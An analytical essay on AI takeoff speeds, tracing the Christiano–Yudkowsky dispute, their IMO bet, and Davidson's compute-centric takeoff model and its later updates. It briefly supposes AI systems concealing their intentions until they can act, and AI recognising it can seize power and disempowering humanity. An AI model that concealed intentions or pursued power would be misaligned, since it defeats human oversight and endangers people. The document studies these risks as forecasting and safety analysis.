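# Tom Davidson's takeoff models and the Christiano–Yudkowsky dispute

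## What Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about, 2013 to 2021

AI "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from clearly useful to matching and then passing humans at almost all cognitive work. Researchers disagree about whether this will happen continuously or in a sudden jump, and about how long it will take. The best-known dispute is between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, and Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center. Tom Davidson, a researcher first at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and then at the research group Forethought, later built numerical models of takeoff. He thanks both men for feedback in his 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*.

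Part of the trouble is vocabulary. "Fast" and "slow" describe calendar time. On a scale that the research project AI Impacts takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. "Continuous" describes the size of the steps: a slightly weaker system comes before each new system, so nothing leaps far ahead of the trend. In AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the size of a leap is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same improvement. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can readily do about any cognitive task as well as a human professional.)

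A takeoff can be continuous and still short. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is too steep to ski down even though no point is much higher than the points a millimetre away. Christiano calls the outcome he expects "slow takeoff", which has misled many readers. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that his continuous takeoff is still much faster than in any mainstream view of the future.

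### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

The dispute grew out of an older one between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. In late 2008 they argued in a long series of blog posts over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, an event they nicknamed "foom". Yudkowsky tried to state his side of that debate more precisely in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

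Yudkowsky started from an idea of the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any human at designing machines could design a still better one, and so on. Whether the process runs away depends on how much extra thinking an AI gets back when it spends its thinking on faster computers or better algorithms for itself, and on whether it can invest that gain again. Yudkowsky calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment.

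His illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The key number, k, is how many new neutrons each neutron produces, on average, through the fissions it causes. Below 1 the reaction dies out; above 1 it grows exponentially. Fermi ran the pile at k = 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, from the decay of fission products. Had k been 1.0006 without those delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The team had been adding the same uranium bricks all along. Yudkowsky says he intends no argument by analogy here, but he keeps the number k as a metaphor and sets out three cases:

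- With k below 1 there is an "intelligence fizzle". An amount of work w buys an improvement of only log(w), reinvesting that yields log(w + log(w)), and the series soon stops growing.
- With k slightly above 1 there is an "intelligence combustion". AI joins the economy as one more contributor and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributes this view, roughly, to Hanson, who had predicted economic doubling times of between a month and a year.
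- With k well above 1, and reinvestment possible on short timescales, there is an "intelligence explosion". The AI rewrites its software or obtains more existing hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky expects the explosion. He is much less definite about its speed than his reputation suggests. The stretch between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence "might be months or years, or days or seconds", and on when it will begin he writes that he does not know which decade and neither does anyone else. He gives one reason to lean towards the short end. An agent choosing among investments will take the one that compounds fastest, and a gain of 0.1% an hour beats a hundredfold gain in a year. (Compounded for a year, it comes to more than six-thousandfold.)

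The 2013 paper also doesn't depend on progress being strictly discontinuous. Yudkowsky writes that a heap of uranium undergoing a chain reaction is "insufficiently smooth for policy purposes despite its physically continuous behavior", and he lists the smoothness of early self-improvement as an open question.

Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, which suggests that intelligence did not get steeply harder to improve at each stage. He also argues that because the brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, more efficient neural designs would have led to smaller brains if the benefits of extra thinking no longer justified the energy it used. Brains grew instead, so he infers that better algorithms made additional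 brain tissue more useful.

The obvious reply is that humans reached the Moon because there are billions of them and they can talk and write, a gain that a species makes only once. Yudkowsky accepts that humans crossed such a threshold, but he doubts that such a young species is already 99% of the way past it. He imagines thousands of Einsteins who could copy skills directly from one mind to another. His argument seems fair, but it rests on a single species, and he concedes that brain sizes tell us "very little quantitatively" about the relevant growth curves. He therefore proposes in the paper that each side write down its curves formally, so that historical evidence can rule some of them out. Davidson's models, a decade later, consist of curves of this kind.

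### A slightly worse version first

By then Christiano had taken Hanson's place in the argument. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander writes that the "gradualist torch" passed to Christiano. Hanson had expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, which looked less likely as machine learning advanced.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that competition will lead to AI that transforms the world before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI. A slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly less intelligent AI first, and its economic and military effects will be nearly as large. If a project can raise some sum to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier it was probably profitable for someone to raise half as much to train an AI that would merely transform it.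 Because many actors are looking for such opportunities, Christiano expects that nobody will be able to build an overwhelmingly powerful AI before weaker AI has changed the world.

Chimpanzees and humans look like a counterexample to steady progress, because they have nearly the same brain but achieve wildly different results. Christiano answers that evolution selected for reproductive success, not for what made humans powerful, and that a trait can change abruptly as a side effect when nothing is selecting for it. Chimpanzees are nearly useless at technology because nothing optimised them for it. AI developers will optimise for usefulness from the start, so he expects usefulness to climb steadily. AI Impacts reviewed the arguments for a jump and reached a similar verdict. It found none that justified putting the probability of a large discontinuity above the very low base rate for technologies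 in general, though it called the question open.

In his first comments, preserved in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Yudkowsky said that hominids got good at science and engineering very quickly, and that he could not see how evolution's indifference to those skills answered this point. In the same post, his colleague Nate Soares objected to the word "discontinuity". He expected people to build new systems that learn along much steeper curves than the old ones, and said the real question was whether early AGI would come from these new systems or from improvements to existing ones. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that she had always used "discontinuity" to mean one system doing much better than its predecessor, so changing the word did not resolve the disagreement.

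Christiano also proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. At its recent growth rate of 3 to 4% a year, world output doubles in about twenty years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. He thought AI would take years, rather than months or decades, to go from very powerful to incredibly powerful.

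A takeoff can pass this test for slowness even if AI goes from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a case in which AI can substitute perfectly for human workers and AI output triples every year. If human output is 100, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output rises from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 of human output, a little over 1%, and the total was about 101. Growth in AI output alone almost doubled the total over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete the doubling.

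This is also why Christiano says that slower takeoff means more impact sooner. For any given arrival date of superintelligence, a slow takeoff means that weaker AI has already been remaking the economy for years, and people have to deal with superintelligence in a world where, in his words, "crazy stuff is already happening". In a fast takeoff, the years just before that date look fairly ordinary.

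### The September 2021 exchange

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay section by section in a chat channel, and then the two debated it live. In the transcript, Yudkowsky calls it disingenuous to say that a slow takeoff brings large effects "sooner". He says the two sides don't agree on a date for superintelligence, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects later, counting from 2021. Each man is right relative to his own starting point, because Christiano counts back from superintelligence and Yudkowsky counts forward from the present.

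Yudkowsky also rejected the essay's picture of fast takeoff, in which annual growth rises quickly from 3% to 3,000%. He expected world growth to stay at about 5% until AI killed everyone. Regulation was a large part of his reasoning. He argued that designing a vaccine already takes about a day and the rest of the time is spent getting permission to sell it, so smarter AI would change little until it was smart enough to get around governments altogether.

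Yudkowsky's central objection was to Christiano's inference that a "slightly worse" AI would have "almost as great an effect". He asked where he could find a company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's value, or a forerunner of Bitcoin with a tenth of its transactions. The Chicago nuclear pile, he argued, was almost critical an hour before it went critical, but was no use to anyone at that point. Similarly, an AI that could hide 95% of its intentions would wait to act until it could hide all of them. He thought Christiano's argument about evolution showed only that AI might develop differently. In his view, the evolution of humans still proved that some small design changes open up a huge range of abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for.

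Christiano set aside the complaint about framing and addressed the mechanism. He said that at some point AI will make humans and AI together twice as productive at improving AI. The next doubling may then take six months, and the one after it three. He could not see why AI would overtake human researchers only when it was doubling in ability every ten seconds, since it would already have overtaken them when it was about as fast as they were. If the last system could foom in a day, some system years earlier could have foomed in a month, and would have done so first.

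Yudkowsky kept citing AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a break in the trend. Christiano replied that large gains take little effort where few people have tried. Work on computer Go had moved from lone programmers to a corporate laboratory, and even then he thought the jump was worth only a few years of progress. He expected that by the time of AGI, trillions of dollars would have gone into the field and no easy gains would remain.

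In a follow-up the next day, Yudkowsky addressed the weak point in this argument, which is that heavy investment in a field can still miss the approach that produces the breakthrough. The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for little of the world's spending on vehicles, and many firms were spending billions on better software while only one medium-sized team was building anything like AlphaGo. He could imagine investment going directly into the approach that leads to AGI, but he would not accept that as the default. This seems to me the most useful part of the exchange, because it turns a clash of intuitions about smoothness into a question people can investigate, namely how many groups are working on the approach that leads to AGI.

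Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the speed of AI progress can be measured. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computation needed for a given task falls, a quantity that Davidson's 2023 model depends on. Yudkowsky said this would be "cool to measure" but not obviously relevant to anything important.

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find bets. Christiano forecast that Codex, OpenAI's new programming model, would start below $10 million a year in revenue and then roughly double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Christiano also proposed betting on whether the world economy would grow 10% in a year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth would fit Christiano's view, but the bet could pay Yudkowsky only once the world was ending. Christiano complained that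 someone who says events keep surprising his opponents should be able to name some of those events in advance.

### The Olympiad forecasts

That November they found one disagreement they could test, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard by the end of 2025. Christiano's first estimate was far lower, but he raised it after looking up past problems and medal thresholds.

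Christiano recorded the terms of the bet in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at one of the International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO) from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, normally problem six, though problem three would be substituted in some years. Yudkowsky limited his forecast to technical capability and declined to predict whether the developers would publish their code, which the existing "IMO Grand Challenge" required.

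Shortly before the July 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* noted that no AI had yet scored the equivalent of a gold. Days after the contest, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had done so. According to the announcement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model worked through two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and earned 35 of 42 points. Google also reached gold. The Grand Challenge had called for proofs in a formal computer language, but a trader on Manifold's prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* reported that Christiano would concede even if the proofs were informal. The market resolved to yes, with Christiano confirming.

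Yudkowsky earned one "bit" of credit under the scoring rule that Christiano had set out with the terms. He had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, so an observer who trusted them equally beforehand would now favour Yudkowsky two to one. Without a gold, Christiano would have gained about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Some readers thought one bit was too much credit for two guesses that had taken a few hours, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

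He had also said in advance that an AI winning gold might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, since it would suggest that engineering effort and social facts limit progress more than gradual scaling does. He said he would change his estimate less if the AI won without solving the hardest problems. OpenAI's model won gold without solving problem six, which its developers said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* it could not solve.

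The result is weak evidence about continuity. Christiano had warned that theorem proving was a poor test of his claim about crowded fields, because investment in it had been low and there was hardly a trend to extrapolate. Progress was faster than he expected, but a slightly worse version did come first, with AI reaching silver-medal standard in July 2024, a year before the gold.

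## A model in which progress is continuous and takes about three years, 2023

Ten years after Yudkowsky asked both sides to write down their growth curves, Davidson (2023) published some with numbers in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He asks how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks ("20%-AI") to AI that could readily automate all of them ("100%-AI").

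Davidson weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes to their software and workflows within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means that there are also enough computer chips for AI to replace everyone who does the task. 20%-AI could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, since world output is about $100 trillion and roughly half of it goes to labour. Davidson admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. AI could reach 5% through a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars, and by 50% it might already have transformed the economy.

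### What Davidson added to "Bio Anchors"

The framework extends Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Bio Anchors" report, also written at Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020, using biological comparisons such as the computation a human brain performs. She then projected the growth of the largest training runs to find the year in which one would be big enough. Davidson's median estimate is that training AGI would take 10³⁶ FLOP, or arithmetic operations. The largest training run as of mid-2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴.

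Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, so the framework counts "effective compute", which is physical computation multiplied by software efficiency. If software becomes ten times as efficient, each FLOP counts as ten. The effective compute in a training run is therefore software efficiency multiplied by FLOP per dollar and by dollars spent.

Cotra assumed that algorithms and hardware improve at steady exponential rates. Davidson ties both to research spending, using a standard growth model in which discoveries get harder to find. He estimates from historical data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produces about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, and each doubling for software research produces about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. He expects spending to climb steeply once companies and governments "wake up" to AI's value, which in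 his model happens when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks.

His other large change is that AI weaker than AGI does some of the research and enlarges the economy that pays for it. With Cotra's distribution for the training requirement, the median date for AGI moves from 2053 to 2043.

### How far it is from 20%-AI to AGI

In this framework, takeoff time is a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the "effective FLOP gap", meaning how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times, or four orders of magnitude, and he considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

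The gap can't be wider than the distance between current systems and AGI. Davidson judged that AI able to perform 20% of tasks would need more than 10²⁷ effective FLOP, so the gap is at most nine orders of magnitude if AGI needs 10³⁶. He has two main kinds of evidence for the gap's size within that limit.

Some of Davidson's evidence about the gap comes from how language models improve with scale. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, used about 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2, its 2019 model. Davidson tried both and guessed that two more improvements of that size would cross the gap, which suggests a factor of 90,000, or about five orders of magnitude. In the full *Takeoff speeds report* he also uses extrapolated scores on a set of language tests, where models pass 90% on the first test four or five orders of magnitude before they do on the last. He cuts that to three because training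 methods have become more efficient, then adds two because paid work is more varied than the tests.

The other is brain size. Among humans, a brain 10% larger goes with about 4.5 extra IQ points. Making a brain ten times larger takes about 24 such steps, so if the relationship held (Davidson calls this "extrapolating heroically"), the gain would be about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. An AI model ten times larger also needs about ten times more training data, so training it takes about a hundred times more computation, which makes the gap about two orders of magnitude.

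The two estimates differ because the brain comparison puts intelligence on a single scale, while AI is much better suited to some tasks than to others. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do. AI could do a fifth of all work long before it can do the rest if that fifth consists of tasks where it has advantages like this, or where training data is plentiful and answers are easy to check. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, the blog post introducing a draft of the report, Davidson draws a parallel with 1700, when most people farmed. People may since have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks of that time with methods that came nowhere near automating everything.

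Another argument for a small gap is that automating part of a job is awkward, because its tasks depend on one another and the workplace is set up for one person who knows the whole context. Firms usually take decades to reorganise around a new technology, and they won't have time if takeoff lasts only a few years. AI that can do a fifth of the world's work without that reorganisation may therefore already be close to being able to do all of it.

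Four orders of magnitude is a compromise between these arguments, and much of the evidence for it is one researcher's impression of two language models. Davidson acknowledges this and ranks the gap second only to the AGI training requirement among inputs that are both very important and very uncertain.

### From eight years to three

If AI contributes nothing to its own development, Davidson estimates that human investment raises the effective compute of the largest training run by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Part of this growth comes from devoting a larger share of the world's AI chips to a single run, which can't continue forever. When that share stops rising, growth falls to about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Growth averages about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, so a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years to cross.

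The Full Takeoff Model replaces this sum with a simulation of the world economy. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents a public version with inputs anyone can change. At each step, the program calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and, from that, the share of tasks AI can perform. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that the program then divides capital, human labour and effective compute among the production of goods and services, hardware research and software research. The output of these activities determines what is available at the next step.

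Modelling human investment in this much detail adds delays and bottlenecks that the simple calculation leaves out, and takeoff lengthens from eight years to twelve. When AI also does part of the work, takeoff shortens to five years.

Partial automation makes such a difference because it lets people concentrate on the tasks that remain. Suppose a laboratory's staff divide their time evenly among many tasks, and AI takes over a share x of them. The staff can then do 1/(1 − x) times as much work on each remaining task. If AI does the same amount of work on each of its own tasks, total output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x).

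AI can do much more than that, because the laboratory can run many copies. How much the extra work helps depends on how much the remaining human tasks limit output. Davidson represents this with a parameter, ρ, that is negative when tasks are poor substitutes for one another. With unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − x) raised to the power 1 − 1/ρ. His best guess for ρ is −0.5, which gives an upper limit of 1/(1 − x)³.

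| Share of tasks automated | Minimum effect, 1/(1 − x) | Maximum effect, 1/(1 − x)³ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |

Davidson expected the early speed-up to be modest. In his blog post, he guesses that when 20%-AI arrives, AI research will be about 1.3 times as fast if AI has automated 20% of research tasks, and about 1.8 times as fast if it has automated 40%. Both figures are near the bottom of the formula's range. The speed-up grows as automation spreads, and across the whole gap it shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

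The full model also limits what automation can achieve. Some tasks require machines and equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no additional equipment would raise world output only about sixfold, and hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the scarce input is computing power for experiments. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so part of the initial boost fades.

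Davidson's estimate falls by another two years, to about three, when he allows for uncertainty about the inputs. He and his collaborators ran 10,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range of values. Some combinations contradict the evidence. If AGI were fairly easy to train and the gap very wide, for example, AI would already be automating a noticeable share of the economy. They redrew such cases, which lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3 and shortened the typical takeoff to about four years. The simulations also allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work, which means AI is already doing a good deal of the research when takeoff starts. This lowers the median takeoff to about three years.

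The table shows the resulting distribution and Davidson's personal estimates, which allow for what the model leaves out. All figures assume that full automation arrives by 2100.

| Years from 20% to 100% | 10th percentile | 50th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cognitive tasks, simulated | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| All cognitive tasks, Davidson's estimate | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
| AI research tasks only, simulated | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
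| AI research tasks only, Davidson's estimate | 1 | 5 | 25 |

Davidson's adjustments widen the range in both directions. He added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly to allow for a sudden jump in ability. He also made takeoff about 30% longer in general, because developers need time to gather data and put new systems to work. The median for the whole economy hardly changes, but he now gives a 10% chance that takeoff lasts less than four months and a 10% chance that it lasts more than twenty years.

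### Easier AGI, faster takeoff

The training requirement for AGI affects takeoff speed more than any other input. If AGI is easy to train, there is less room for a wide gap between current systems and AGI. When developers reach 20%-AI, they will also still be using a small fraction of the world's chips for their largest training run, so they can cross much of the gap by using more chips. Early AGI and fast takeoff therefore tend to go together. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10³⁶ FLOP to about 10³¹, the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033.

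For a fixed AGI requirement, the relationship reverses. Suppose AGI needs 10³⁶ effective FLOP. 20%-AI then needs 10³² if the gap is four orders of magnitude, and 10³⁴ if it is two. With the narrower gap, 20%-AI arrives later and has less time to speed up research and attract investment. The wider gap therefore gives a slower takeoff and an earlier AGI.

The model is therefore compatible with both sides of the 2021 dispute over the word "sooner". Christiano's claim holds if the difficulty of AGI is fixed, and Yudkowsky's makes sense if people who expect a slow takeoff also think AGI is harder to build.

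### Ability and impact

All of these durations are for growth in what AI could do, which Davidson calls "capabilities takeoff". He separates this from "impact takeoff", the growth of AI's actual effect on the world, which Christiano's test of economic doublings measures. Davidson thinks impact probably matters more but trusts his forecasts of it less, because regulation, equipment shortages and the work of fitting AI into existing businesses all affect it.

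Ten years before full automation, world output in the simulations doubles every 21 years. Five years before, it doubles every 8.4 years; two years before, every 2.4 years; and one year before, every 0.7 years. Davidson warns that these rates are too high because the model assumes that people deploy each new AI immediately.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimates that, if developers can make AGI do what they intend, AI will go from being used in 20% of economic tasks to more than 95% in about ten years. The corresponding growth in what AI is able to do would take about three years. He expects use to lag behind ability because new technologies usually take decades to show up in growth figures, workers and firms will resist being replaced, and people will hesitate to hand over important decisions.

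Davidson expects AI's impact to rise abruptly if developers fail to control AGI. The impact could stay small while humans decide where to use AI, until AI systems recognise that they can take power and try to do so. He gives about a 15% chance that when AI first becomes able to disempower humanity, it will be adding less than $3 trillion a year (about 3% of world output) to the economy outside AI research. Continuous growth in ability is therefore compatible with a future much like the one Yudkowsky described in 2021, in which the economy looks ordinary until very late.

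### How the 2023 inputs have aged

By 2026 the model's dates were outdated, mainly because software had improved faster than it assumed. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Their forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, but they had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the measured figure was about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image-recognition programs. Davidson kept her cautious rate, although he noted that most measurements showed faster progress and that a higher rate would bring AGI two to five years closer and speed up takeoff.

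Growth of 10.7-fold a year is about one order of magnitude a year. If it continued, the simple calculation that gave eight years to close a gap of four orders of magnitude would give about four years, before any help from AI. Alexander also cites a rerun of Davidson's model with updated figures, which puts AGI in 2030. That rerun also assumes a much lower training requirement, so faster growth explains only part of the change.

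The software figure is still very uncertain. A newsletter from Epoch AI estimates that software improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Its author suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data, and that some improvements in algorithms help mainly in very large training runs. The second possibility would be a problem for Davidson's framework, which multiplies software by hardware as though each could improve without the other.

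Investment has risen quickly, as Davidson expected after "wake up". Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, puts AI capital spending at perhaps $600 billion for the year and says the world's available computing power is tripling annually. Davidson had assumed that after "wake up" chip spending and FLOP per dollar would at first each double about every three years, for combined growth of about 1.6-fold a year.

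Chip prices have fit the model less well. The cost of renting an H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026 as demand outran supply. Davidson mentioned in a footnote that heavy demand might push chip prices up, but he did not analyse the effect.

### Continuity is an assumption

Davidson's model assumes that takeoff is continuous, so it can't be evidence for continuity, though better inputs can improve its estimate of how long takeoff lasts. In the model, AI's abilities rise smoothly with effective compute, and the share of tasks it can perform rises smoothly between the thresholds for 20% and 100%. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, list this assumption among the limitations. The model can support the slides' conclusion that takeoff is "pretty fast" even though "no discontinuities are baked into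 the model".

The simulations can approximate a jump only by making the gap very narrow. If a small design change suddenly opened up a huge range of abilities, as Yudkowsky believes happened in human evolution, AI could cross even a wide gap almost at once, but none of the 10,000 runs would show this. Davidson also assumes that developers will reach AGI by improving and enlarging current kinds of systems. This excludes the possibility, which Yudkowsky illustrated with the Wright brothers, that the decisive approach is one few people are funding.

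Evidence for continuity has to come from the record of AI progress. Alexander thinks the record up to early 2026 mostly favours Cotra's bet on smooth, measurable improvement. He finds no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected. The main surprise he identifies came in 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering and the length of tasks AI could complete started to grow faster.

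## Where the report stands between the two sides, and how they answered

Davidson agrees with Christiano that takeoff will probably be continuous, but he forecasts a much shorter one than the phrase "slow takeoff" suggests. He says in a footnote that his conclusion can be read as a reply to Christiano's 2018 essay, and that a continuous takeoff "may yet be very fast".

Davidson estimates in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that, even without jumps, the step from 20%-AI to 100%-AI has about a 15% chance of taking less than a year and about a 60% chance of taking less than five. When he allows for jumps, the chance of a takeoff under a year rises to about 25%.

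One of Davidson's arguments for a very short takeoff uses chimpanzees, as Yudkowsky's often do. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. Perhaps chimpanzees couldn't do a fifth of human work even if evolution had optimised them for it. In that case, tripling the size of an AI model might be enough to get from 20%-AI to 100%-AI. This would take roughly ten times the computation, because a larger model also needs more data. Davidson expects effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. A tenfold increase would take about 17 months at fivefold a year and six months at a hundredfold.

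Davidson also argues that a very slow takeoff is unlikely. He finds it hard to believe that AI short of AGI could be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year for decades before AGI arrives, unless AGI is extremely hard to train. AI that valuable would attract huge investment and speed up research, so developers would probably reach AGI within about ten years. In his experiments with the model, he struggled to get a longer takeoff without assuming that AGI needs at least 10³⁸ FLOP, a hundred times his median. This is compatible with Christiano's view, since he expected takeoff to last years rather than decades.

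The evidence from board games is awkward for Davidson. AI Impacts found that computers took decades to cross the range of human ability in chess, Go and draughts. Davidson includes this finding in his strongest case for a slow takeoff and calls it a very important topic for further research. One possible explanation is that game-playing programs attracted less investment and did not speed up their own development. Another is that the range from beginner to champion is much wider than the range among professional players.

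### What the report takes from Yudkowsky

Davidson describes his model as one possible quantitative version of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the 2013 paper in which Yudkowsky asked for formal growth curves but didn't estimate them. He also points out that Yudkowsky doesn't argue in the paper for a takeoff of weeks rather than years, so Davidson's median of three years doesn't conflict with it.

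The two are closer on what happens after AGI. Davidson's best guess is that superintelligence follows in less than a year unless people deliberately slow down. Once AGI exists, developers could run enough copies of it to multiply the mental work going into AI software more than tenfold. Software efficiency was already doubling roughly once a year with human researchers alone, and he expects the first doubling after AGI to take a month or less. On Bostrom's scale, which measures takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, a takeoff of several months is only "moderate".

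Davidson also accepts much of Yudkowsky's argument that the economy may give little warning. His model puts several years between AI that adds $10 trillion a year to world output and AI that could kill everyone. Because businesses adopt technology slowly, he expects the real interval to be many years shorter and "plausibly negative", so the dangerous AI could come first.

Davidson still gives only about a 15% chance that AI capable of disempowering humanity will come before AI adds $3 trillion a year. AI could produce that much by doing about 6% of cognitive tasks, and he expects it to be able to do more than 60% of them, and probably more than 85%, before it can disempower humanity. Developers also train AI to do paid work, and they will try to keep it from being able to seize power.

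### The 6% chance of a jump

Davidson tentatively gives about a 6% chance to a "substantial discontinuity" around the human range, meaning a single step that equals more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. He finds the specific arguments for such a jump unconvincing, though he acknowledges that discontinuities in technology aren't very rare.

Davidson thinks Yudkowsky's view of takeoff rests partly on how he interprets the step from chimpanzees to humans, and Davidson discussed that step with Soares. The *Takeoff speeds report* says that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky work, expect a rapid change from "shallow" AI systems, which aren't much help to science, to "deep" ones that can do almost all of it. In Davidson's terms, they think the effective FLOP gap is small. He lists the reasons for their view as a question for further research.

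Christiano's reply to the chimpanzee argument was that evolution wasn't selecting for technology. Davidson considers a version of the argument that avoids this reply. Suppose evolution had been selecting for speed. It would produce cheetahs and falcons, and then, by a fluke, humans, who run slowly but eventually build cars and rockets. Humans would then have made a huge leap in speed, the trait evolution was selecting for.

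Davidson counts this as weak evidence for a sudden jump. He thinks we would be two or three times as likely to see it if a new technique could transform AI within a few months than if none could. Evidence of that strength would raise a 2% probability to between 4% and 6%. He doesn't give it more weight because nobody has observed evolution selecting for speed, humans are a single example, and AI research works differently from evolution. The comparison would be closer if AI research consisted of one enormous training run.

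David Schneider-Joseph, who reviewed a draft of the report, gives another reply in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. He argues that primate brains share a similar design, so an enlarged chimpanzee brain should overtake humans at almost everything at about the same time. AI is designed differently and will probably be useful in many kinds of work before it overtakes humans in all of them. He doesn't think this settles the matter, because AI could be so good at some things that its weaknesses elsewhere hardly matter, just as humans' ingenuity makes up for their slow running.

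Davidson's 6% probability of a substantial jump is hard to reconcile with the rest of his forecast. He adds ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff in under a year, mostly to account for jumps. The two figures are consistent only if smaller jumps account for part of the difference. He says that his probabilities are not robust.

### Christiano's test applied to the model

Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output completed a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling. Davidson turns this into a ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2 and then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls a takeoff fast if any ratio reaches 4 and slow if none exceeds 2, and he reports that Christiano's best guess in 2017 was about 2. In the historical data Davidson uses, the ratios were between 2 and 3 from 1100 to 1913 and have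 been below 2 since.

In the simulations, the median doubling times at five, two and one years before full automation are 8.4, 2.4 and 0.7 years. Dividing each figure by the next gives ratios of about 3.5 and 3.4, which fall between Davidson's thresholds for slow and fast takeoff. However, each doubling time reflects the growth rate on a single date, and output doesn't quite double between one date and the next, so these aren't the ratios his definition uses.

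Christiano's original wording gives a less favourable result. If growth speeds up smoothly between those dates, the first one-year doubling starts a little under two years before full automation. Over the preceding four years, output grows by roughly 75% to 90%, depending on how one fills in the missing years. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires 100%, so the takeoff narrowly fails it. The doubling before the one-year doubling takes about four and a half to seven years, so the ratio is high enough for Davidson to call the takeoff fast.

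If the four-year interval is allowed to overlap with the one-year doubling, the takeoff passes, but so would almost any other, because the four years could include most of the one-year doubling that is supposed to follow them.

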